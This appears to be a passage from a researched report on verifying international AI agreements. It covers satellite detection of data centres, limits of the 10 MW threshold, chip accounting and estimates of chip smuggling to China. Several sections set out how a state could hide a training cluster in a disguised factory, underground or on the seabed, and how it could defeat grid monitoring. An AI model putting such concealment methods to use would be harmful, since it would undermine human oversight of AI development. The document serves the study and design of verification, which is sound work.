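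Bigger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. The researchers expect that design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

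The type of chip is often the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI usually infers it from estimates of which companies own which chips. If an analyst correctly measured 170 MW at Horinger but assumed chips as efficient as those in Abilene, the estimate would be about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in more detail. The first is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground and a perimeter. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steelwork seemed to be only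 nearing completion.

The study's other site is the first Colossus data centre in Memphis. A local utility had published the capacity of one large substation there, 150 MW. A newer substation was about the same size, so the study inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. Such estimates are precise enough to distinguish a 300 MW site from a 30 MW one, but not to check compliance with a limit of, say, 250 MW.

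In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, though the owner had permits for only 15. According to the study, a satellite could have counted them too. A verifier could check a declared site in the same way.

The study expresses more doubt about finding a site that nobody has reported, because large data centres vary a lot and their buildings may be too generic to recognise without knowing where to look. AI computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were also sceptical in 2024, arguing that the number, type and power use of chips are hard to determine from images. The study acknowledges that satellite images cannot show the chips, but describes the images as still useful for broad estimates of capacity.

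Finding a data centre by satellite is difficult partly because of the same trade-off between detail and coverage that limited Cold War reconnaissance satellites. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites cover large areas often, but each pixel is 10 metres wide. A building of 6,400 square metres would occupy about 64 pixels, enough to notice new construction but far too few to see a cooling fan. Counting fans takes a resolution of about 30 cm. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost at least $144 million, and probably much more at the resolution needed. A government could afford that, but people or software would then have to examine the images.

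A verifier can save money by buying detailed images only where free ones show new construction. According to the study, most data centres take 18 to 30 months to plan and build, much longer than the 90-day run, and construction makes easily visible changes to the ground. This approach works less well if the developer puts the chips in an existing building.

### How much has Epoch AI found?

When the survey began in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the survey covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

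Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15% figure to a later total of 20.2 million chips, but this probably understates how much Epoch AI had located by then.

These percentages are not detection probabilities, because Epoch AI did not look for all of the world's computing. The survey mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An American site built only for the 90-day run would draw less than half of the 100 MW, so it might not qualify. Epoch AI also says that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find. Coverage tripled in a year, which suggests that it was limited more by the researchers' effort than by how visible the sites were. But most of the sites are American and the researchers usually started from a public clue,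 so a survey of a secretive country might find a much smaller share.

### Where the 10 MW limit comes from

Discussions of AI verification often assume that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten base this limit on a single program, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

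The perfect score is a weak basis for a general limit, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the test, and the score means little if there were only a few. A program that finds 74% of large data centres still has a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten. To rule out a detection probability below 90% with 95% confidence, the test would need about 30 sites without a miss. To rule out one below 97%, it would need about 100.

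We can't conclude much about small sites from the four misses either. A program that finds half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest site it missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the test included nothing between that and 10 MW, so we can't tell whether the program starts to fail at 4 MW or at 9 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false alarm rate, and even a low one would produce many false leads in a wide search. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, automatic detection is mostly a concept so far, partly because data centres are hard to tell from other industrial buildings. Clymer's program is evidence that automatic detection can work on some sites, but not that it would work across a whole country.

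Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on one analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than outside researchers. The limit could therefore be too high or too low.

The two versions of the limit, 10,000 H100s and 10 MW, also differ slightly. At 1.3 to 1.5 kW per chip, 10,000 H100s draw 13 to 15 MW, so 10 MW supplies only about 6,700 to 7,700. With chips like those in Abilene, 10 MW would supply about 12,000 H100-equivalents. If visibility depends on heat, as the use of cooling equipment suggests, megawatts are the better unit, and more computing will fit under the limit as chips improve.

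### Why smaller sites blend in

Detection should get harder below roughly 10 MW, because smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare manufacturers' designs with US government surveys of commercial buildings. The last column of the table shows the largest run that a site of each size could complete in about 290 days, at the efficiency assumed earlier.

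| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings | Run in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of others | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of any kind: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
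| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

A 10 MW data centre's cooling plant looks far too big for its building. The type of cooling tower it uses normally makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and most such towers stand beside very large buildings, but the data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres. This mismatch is a better clue than a tower alone, which is not proof because 3% of a million smaller buildings, or 30,000, also have one.

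At 1 MW, a data centre's cooling equipment barely distinguishes it from other buildings, because hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same air-cooled chillers. A 0.1 MW data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units like those on almost half of American commercial buildings. In less than a year, such a container could complete the smallest training run that the strictest proposal would ban.

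Electricity records have a similar problem. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from most commercial buildings but not from aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, so a steady load of 42 to 48 MW would not stand out by itself.

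There are also far more small data centres to check than large ones. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could conceivably visit every site above 10 MW. To check the smaller sites, they would also have to consider cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses with a steady load of about 0.1 MW, and the United States alone has millions of these.

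## Could a large data centre be hidden from satellites and other sensors?

A state could probably hide a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents from satellites, and perhaps one with 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of either size, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They say that active concealment needs more study and that its potential is very uncertain. Their conclusion would be true whether sensors found 10% of hidden sites or 95%, so it does not establish how likely detection is.

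No public field test appears to have measured the real figure. The test behind the 10 MW limit used only data centres that nobody had disguised. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, called for exercises in which one team tries to get round a verification system, but the public evidence still consists of engineering estimates and experience with other hidden sites, mainly military tunnels. The estimates cover three settings:

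| Setting | What becomes harder to detect | What remains | When detection is most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industrial building | The building's purpose | Heat, power use, deliveries that don't fit the supposed business | While workers install power and cooling equipment |
| Underground | The building and everything in it | Excavated rock, entrances, power lines, outlets for warm air or water | During digging |
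| Under the sea | The whole site, and usually its heat | Shipyard work, cable laying, repair ships, a faint hum | During construction and repairs |

### A data centre disguised as a factory

An existing factory gives a hider a big advantage because most of the construction is already done. Teague and colleagues regard a disguised industrial building as the easiest of the three options, because equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without attracting attention. Some of the equipment that would reveal a data centre may be indoors anyway. According to the Federation of American Scientists, builders in hot, dry countries sometimes put substations indoors, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors everywhere.

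Heat is a bigger problem for the hider. A site drawing 45 MW, enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, would release about 7 kW of heat per square metre of floor, or seven times the intensity of full sunlight. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single rack of recent AI chips uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres. Blowing air out through the walls can't remove that much heat, so the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors.

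The missile shed that Katz imagined could look like any light industrial building because a stored missile gives off almost no heat. A disguised data centre would have to resemble a business that needs a lot of cooling, such as a chemical plant, and those are far less common than plain sheds.

Researchers disagree about how much infrared imaging would help a verifier. Wasil and colleagues call it particularly promising, since heat is hard to mask. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues instead that a state could fairly easily hide the difference in cooling between an AI data centre and an ordinary one. The disagreement may be partly about the size of the site, since the second paper considers clusters of 5,000 H100s, which draw about 6 MW. The heat from a 45 MW site would probably reveal at least that it used a lot of energy. But an infrared sensor measures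 how hot a surface is, not how much heat leaves it, and a cooling tower can remove 30 MW without becoming very hot because it gets rid of much of that heat by evaporating water.

A verifier could also check whether a site's traffic fits its supposed business. A smelter takes in ore and sends out metal every day, while a data centre receives little except spare parts once its chips have arrived. Imagery analysts already use a similar clue when they classify a large building as a warehouse because it has only lorries and loading bays around it. The check would fail if a real factory operated on the same site.

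Intercepting communications would help less, because the chips exchange most of their data over cables inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the traffic that leaves the site as modest and intermittent.

A disguised site is easiest to catch while workers are fitting it out. Once a data centre is running, the only visible activity may be the staff's vehicles, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The fitting-out stage can be short. Epoch AI reports that xAI built the first cluster at its Colossus site in 122 days, after being told it would take two years. Satellites would pass over many times in four months, but an analyst would need some reason to look at that building.

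### What electricity use can reveal

A hidden data centre needs as much electricity as an open one. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could obtain the other country's grid records, by espionage if necessary, or measure grid activity with its own devices. It could then estimate how much computing that electricity would support. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated.

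This calculation works only if the verifier knows that the electricity goes to AI chips. That is hard to tell even when nobody is hiding anything, because smelters and paper mills also use a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten say the same of large hospitals and university campuses.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match for a large data centre, since they too are full of computers. Some American mines can draw up to 500 MW, more than three times what 100,000 H100s need. However, a mine's owner can prove what it does, because anyone can check the results of mining quickly and with near certainty (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). If the owner cooperated, inspectors could therefore check whether the mine had produced as much as its electricity use implied. A smelter's owner could show them sales records, but those are easier to fake.

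A smaller cluster would hardly stand out at all. The 6 MW that 5,000 H100s draw is about what 5,500 American homes use.

A state can also generate power on site, which Koopmanschap and Barten think would defeat grid monitoring fairly easily at any size. But the generators would make the site easier to detect in other ways. If a gas plant turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, supplying 45 MW creates another 68 MW of waste heat. The whole site then gives off two and a half times as much heat as the data centre alone, which makes it a better target for infrared sensors. The plant also needs a fuel supply, and its turbines have exhaust stacks that analysts can count from above, as they did at Colossus.

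However, on-site power is not suspicious in itself. The Stargate site in Abilene planned to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, and many companies now use both. As on-site generation becomes more common, a private power plant will be weaker evidence of concealment.

Existing power sources are harder to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. It concludes that a state could probably supply hundreds of megawatts in secret, though not easily. Wasil and colleagues mention that a data centre could be placed inside a power station. A verifier would then have to compare the electricity the station generated with what it sent to the grid. A 45 MW data centre would use only 4.5% of the output of a 1,000 MW station, which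 could easily be smaller than the error in an outsider's estimate.

Better evidence might come from the power line. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues wrote *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (1999) for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. They reported that magnetic sensors on an aircraft could detect power lines up to 40 km away, or buried as deep as 100 metres. A small device on or near the line could then record how the current changed over time. It could also detect distortions in the electrical waveform, which depend on the kind of equipment the line supplies.

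Such a device might even detect the regular rise and fall in power that training causes, which researchers have so far found only in simulated data. But somebody would have to place the device within about 100 metres of the line, in a country that would presumably object.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat a building's appearance and its power use as independent clues, so a site that passed one check might still fail the other. This assumption is reasonable for a private company, but less convincing for a government that can disguise the building and also controls the utility that keeps its power records.

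### Underground sites

Rock blocks overhead sensors, so a verifier has to look for signs of digging and for whatever connects the site to the surface. A hall for 32,000 H100s, with 6,400 square metres of floor and a 5-metre ceiling, would take up 32,000 cubic metres. Digging it out of solid rock would produce about 84,000 tonnes of waste, roughly half as much as digging the cavity for a hidden 1-kiloton nuclear test. A state that already had a suitable mine or tunnel would have much less rock to remove.

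Some digging methods are more visible than others. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, explains that crews usually build large underground halls by digging a pit, constructing the building inside it and covering it with earth. When somebody alleged that Iran had built a secret centrifuge plant at Matiran between 2004 and 2008, analysts found many satellite images of the site from those years. None showed a pit or any other construction, and the ground was too flat for a tunnel into a hillside. The lack of any sign of digging was strong evidence against the allegation, because the images would very probably have shown a pit.

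A facility inside a mountain is harder to observe, but work outside can still show how far construction has progressed. Analysts could not see the new centrifuge hall that Iran was building inside a mountain at Natanz. Defense One (2021) reported that the analysts used AI tools to help track construction workers on the surface and estimated that the hall was 18 to 24 months from completion.

Radar satellites can sometimes detect shallow digging after it has finished, because the ground above slowly sinks. Happer and colleagues describe a British tunnel 4.25 metres wide and 13.4 metres deep in clay. The surface above it had sunk 2.2 cm after 23 days and 8 cm after 504 days. A radar satellite can measure this by comparing the phase of the echoes (where each returning wave is in its cycle) from two passes. For the European satellite ERS-1, one full cycle corresponded to 28 mm of ground movement,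 so 8 cm would have appeared as almost three cycles. The method suits soft ground and depths of up to a few tens of metres, and would probably miss a hall deep in solid rock.

Once built, an underground data centre has to get rid of far more heat than a missile store or a command bunker. To carry away 45 MW in air that warms by 15°C, fans would need to move about 2,500 cubic metres every second. At 10 metres a second, that requires openings totalling 250 square metres, equal to a square hole 16 metres across. Water can carry the same heat in a much smaller flow, about 1.1 cubic metres a second if it warms by 10°C. If the water came out at one point, into a lake or a slow river, it might leave a warm patch that infrared sensors could detect.

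Hot air from a vent also makes the scene behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated that an observer 3 km away could easily detect the shimmer with a lens only 6 cm wide, if the background was several kilometres beyond the vent. Detecting it from above would be very difficult, because the ground is only a few metres behind the hot air. Like several other sensors in their study, this one needs somebody on the ground nearby.

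Vibration sensors have to be even closer. The best frequencies for locating a machine fade within about 20 to 60 metres in soil and 200 to 600 metres in rock. Sensors clearly recorded a tunnel-boring machine working 50 metres below them, but it was using a megawatt of power to cut through rock. Fans and pumps shake the ground much less. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore describe vibration sensing as a way to confirm a suspicion about a site rather than to search for sites.

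### What the hunt for military tunnels suggests

Underground military sites have been hard to find. From 1974 to 1990, the South Korean and US armies searched for North Korean tunnels beneath the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Hundreds of people took part, using seismic sensors, aerial photographs and a fleet of drilling rigs, and they found four tunnels. Defectors had indicated that North Korea completed about a dozen by the 1970s, so the searchers may have found only a third of them, or fewer.

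According to Happer and colleagues, the tunnels were found mainly through defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. Drilling and sensors mostly helped to pinpoint tunnels that somebody had already reported. They concluded that structures deeper than about 30 metres are very hard to find, even when searchers can work on the ground above them.

Governments still find it difficult to detect underground facilities. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has a centre devoted to them, as The Space Review notes. Howard, Wright and Howard, in *Enhancing Deep Cavity Detection Using Orthogonal Measurement Techniques*, describe the ability to detect such facilities as "a critical gap" and report that searches have been effective only for shallow tunnels. They used thermal cameras on aircraft to try to detect a tunnel in California's Mojave area whose exact location they already knew, but the images were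 not good enough for the planned analysis. The flights missed the times when the ground above the tunnel should have differed most in temperature from its surroundings, and some of the cameras were noisier than expected.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures* states that detection currently relies on "random tips and human intelligence". The laboratory has since located a tunnel by sending sound upward from boreholes, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. This was a field test, but the team had built the tunnel and could drill on its own land.

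These cases probably make a hidden data centre seem somewhat harder to find than it would be. An infiltration tunnel uses little electricity and gives off little heat, and the Mojave tunnel had no machinery for the cameras to detect. An underground data centre with tens of megawatts of equipment would be easier to notice, especially from its power line and cooling.

On the other hand, a company might have an honest reason to build a data centre underground. Commercial data centres already operate in bunkers, such as Pionen in Stockholm. Miller (2026) reports in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* that drone strikes on several Amazon facilities have led the industry to discuss protected sites more, though going underground is expensive. If many companies built underground, a verifier who treated every powered tunnel as suspicious would raise more false alarms.

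### Under the sea

Data centres on the seabed already exist, but they are tiny by AI standards. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran a sealed steel capsule 36 metres deep off Scotland's Orkney islands, which held 864 servers and drew 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander operates a few hundred servers in each of its capsules off Hainan.

Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a leading AI model under water, using a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 150 to 200 MW, at least 600 times the power of Microsoft's capsule. They assume 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, though no underwater capsule that large has been independently confirmed. Spaced 15 to 30 metres apart, the capsules would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables routinely carry more than 200 MW and cold water surrounds the capsules.

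#### Heat

The waste heat would usually disappear into the sea. The rise in water temperature is roughly:

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × h)

Here P is the heat released each second, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster and h is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. A faster current brings more water past the capsules, so each cubic metre warms less.

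For calm water, Teague and colleagues take 150 MW, a current of only 5 mm a second and a cluster 300 metres wide:

150,000,000 / (4,180,000 × 0.005 × 300 × 35) ≈ 0.68°C

In summer a warm upper layer can stop the heat from mixing below about 10 metres. With a mixing depth of 10 metres instead of 35, the water would warm by about 2.4°C, which infrared satellites might detect in a lake or a sheltered inlet.

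Open coastal water usually moves much faster. At 17 cm a second, even a cluster 100 metres wide releasing 200 MW would warm a 10-metre layer of water by only 0.3°C. Sea temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in fairly stable ocean regions, so a satellite would be unlikely to detect the data centre by its heat.

The available satellites make this harder. Each thermal pixel from Landsat-8 is 100 metres wide, so the cluster would fill about two to nine of them. SatVu's new satellite records much finer detail, but in only one infrared band, and measuring sea temperature accurately takes two, to correct for water vapour in the air. Satellites have tracked warm water for up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear power station, but that was a 5,900 MW plant that released its water at the surface from one place.

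#### Sound

Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which is 100 or 120 cycles a second. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels at one metre, on the scale used under water, and assume that a sensor could pick out the hum at 75 decibels. In shallow water, sound loses roughly 15 log<sub>10</sub> r decibels over r metres, so the hum would be detectable 3 km away in the quietest case and about 60 km away in the loudest.

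That formula underestimates how much sound is lost at long distances, where the seabed absorbs more of it. Teague and colleagues think 5 to 20 km is more realistic. Even this is uncertain, since their estimate of the original sound could be wrong by 15 decibels either way.

Sensors with a range of 5 to 20 km would mostly have to be inside the other state's territorial sea, which extends about 22 km from the coast. The US Navy's long-range listening network would be little help, because it relies on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, and existing undersea data centres lie in shallow water. A state could drop floating microphones called sonobuoys, which last up to eight hours. Two of them can locate a source by comparing the directions its sound comes from.

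Even then, it would be hard to tell what was making the noise. Ships' generators, pumping stations and offshore platforms hum at the same frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine produces about 156 decibels, more than the highest estimate for the data centre. An underwater drone could identify the source by scanning the seabed with sonar, and could cover 9 hectares in only a few passes. But a state guarding the site might well detect the drone, so an agreement would have to permit such surveys.

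Teague and colleagues argue that a state would attract suspicion if it refused to allow seabed microphones or drone surveys. Some suspicion would be justified, but a state might also refuse foreign microphones off its coast to keep its submarines secret. As in Iraq, a refusal would be weak evidence of cheating if honest states often refused too.

#### Ships, shipyards and repairs

The best clues would come while the state was building the site. Satellite cameras and radar can't detect capsules 30 metres underwater, but they can monitor the ships and shipyards that such a project needs.

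Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle large power cables. Cable ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter. Only yards that can make pressure hulls could build the capsules. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 yards worldwide could make the capsules. An order for 75 to 100 of them might show up as unusual activity.

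These clues have limits. A verifier who started watching only after an agreement took effect would not have seen earlier cables being laid. A new cable could also be mistaken for part of a wind farm, and Highlander already runs a partly submerged data centre near Shanghai that gets most of its power from one. If companies began to mass-produce capsules, the shipyards would also be a less useful clue.

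Repairs might expose the site later. If the cluster failed as often per chip as the one Meta used for Llama 3, a fault would interrupt training about every half hour. Restarting the software would fix many of these faults, but others would need repair by hand. Microsoft's underwater servers failed only about an eighth as often as similar ones on land, probably in part because their capsule contained dry nitrogen. But the capsule had no AI chips, and nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in the optical links between such chips. The operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships to lift capsules, and regular visits to the same patch of sea would be conspicuous.

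#### Why land is the likelier choice

Teague and colleagues think it would be much harder to build a hidden data centre under the sea than in a mine or a factory. Technicians can walk into a mine or factory to replace a part, and neither needs cable ships or submarine yards. An undersea cluster would be so expensive and slow to build that it would make sense only for a state that cared more about secrecy than about cost.

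They accept that a site on land may be easier to detect once it is running, but they think this matters less than the difficulty of hiding construction at sea. That judgement assumes that somebody is watching during construction. If an agreement began after the capsules were in place, the verifier would have missed its best chance to detect them, and the underwater site might be the hardest of the three to find.

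## What could reveal secret computing capacity that sensors miss?

A data centre can be hidden inside a mountain, but very few factories can make its chips. A verifier can therefore look for hidden computing capacity without first finding the building. It counts the chips that manufacturers have made, works out who owns them, and treats the number it cannot trace as the most that anyone could be hiding. This method, *chip accounting*, depends on accurate records. Insiders, intercepted messages and payments can provide other leads, and an agreement could give inspectors the right to follow them up.

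### How chip accounting works

The closest precedent is the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Operators of declared plants keep books, inspectors check them, and for each period the Agency calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result would be zero with perfect measurements and no theft, but in a real plant it rarely is, because some of the material is dissolved in liquids or stuck in pipes. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could not rule out a loss of 80 kg, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a bomb.

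Chips should be easier, since they are separate objects that a manufacturer can count exactly. But manufacturers mostly don't publish the counts, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes totals estimated from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. As a check, Epoch AI compares the silicon wafers, memory and packaging those chips would have needed with what suppliers could provide.

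Estimates of who owns the chips are rougher. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI computing capacity, has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue at about 11%. At that share in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but a change of two percentage points amounts to 200,000 of every 10 million chips.

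### What the 2026 figures leave over

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data in mid-2026 to estimate how much computing capacity could be hidden. The table's last column shows how many clusters of 32,000 H100s each group could fill. One cluster could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

| Owner | Chips | Share of total | Clusters of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 77.7% | 490 |
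| China, as a group | 1.12 million | 5.5% | 35 |
| Others | 3.36 million | 16.6% | 105 |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% | 630 |

Koopmanschap and Barten present these figures as numbers of chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

The last two groups add up to about 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this too, leaving a rough upper bound of about a million chips on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is very loose, since a million H100s could complete the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about three days. To rule out a single cluster of 32,000 by subtraction alone, a verifier would need to know the totals to within 0.16%, and estimates based on revenue are far less accurate than that.

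Most of the 4.5 million are probably not hidden. Epoch AI says the "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories and projects backed by governments outside the United States. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, had 850 MW of data centre capacity and probably owned more computing than xAI, which had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. So one well-known company may account for a fifth of the "other" row. The Chinese total also consists of ordinary purchases, which Epoch AI has not divided among companies.

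Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, not use, and does not record which country a chip is in. It counts chips when the manufacturer delivers them, often to a server assembler, and installation can follow months later. If sales keep doubling every nine months, the latest three months account for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold, so many chips may be in warehouses or unfinished buildings at any time.

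This weakens the upper bound. The remainder limits only how many chips an unknown owner could be hiding. A company known to have 2 million chips could move 32,000 of them to a secret site without changing the table, and a government that controls its companies could order them to do so.

Customs records give a partial check on where chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That 10% is almost twice China's share in the table. Smuggling might explain some of the difference, but the two figures cover different periods, and the table counts chips by ownership rather than location.

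### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules by buying through companies in other countries. The Chinese total in the table excludes these smuggled chips. Many of them are presumably counted in other rows, under their first buyers.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips and would be roughly a third of China's AI computing. It would fill about twenty of the 32,000-chip clusters.

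The estimate combines two others. One starts from the chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. In the larger case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. In the other, journalists reported that a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. Comparing those counts is a small example of chip accounting, though the gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

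Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. The second step matters more. 100,000 confirmed H100-equivalents imply 125,000 in all if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, but a million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at 530,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, and Epoch AI gives the top of its range for that rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

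The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. Newspaper reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by each dealer's likely sales, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It assumed that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and arrived at an estimate of 700,000 smuggled chips.

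The two results are close, but they share some cases, and both depend heavily on what journalists happened to find. An outside estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, who put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, is well within Epoch AI's range, but it isn't fully independent. Zakaria started from a figure by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's market estimate uses that think tank's method.

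Even the low end of the range, 290,000, shows that sales records can identify a chip's first buyer without showing where the chip goes next. It does not show that China has hidden data centres, because the chips went to many customers and may be running in ordinary buildings that satellites can see. The smugglers were hiding them from American officials, not from the Chinese government. A state breaking a treaty would avoid the open market where reporters counted dealers, so its chips might be harder to trace.

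Ownership records also miss rented computing. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. This did not require bringing any chips into China.

### Why track chips instead of searching for buildings?

Despite these gaps, Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a verifier should concentrate on chips. Their main reason is *distributed training*, in which several data centres train one model over long-distance links. They imagine a state that divides 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw only about 6 MW, below the size at which researchers expect satellite detection to be reliable. Even if splitting the work raised the cost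 by 30%, a government could afford it. The split makes the buildings harder to find but doesn't change the number of chips, so a chip count would still come up 100,000 short.

Google has already used distributed training at large scale, training an early Gemini model across several data centres connected by its own very fast network. A secret project might have to use slower links.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that requiring states to declare every data centre above 5 MW would be too broad. The rule would cover classified government networks, where states would resist inspections. Most of the other sites would have no AI chips, since more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to non-AI work when the paper was written.

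The third reason is that the supply chain is narrow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of plants could record each chip when it was made and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production at those plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make leading AI chips today, because such a factory would be too large and complex.

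Chips made in China are a weak point for tracking, because inspectors in Taiwan would not see them. So far the quantities are small. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, as they tried to build up their own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As that supply grows, American sales records will cover less of China's computing, and tracking will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

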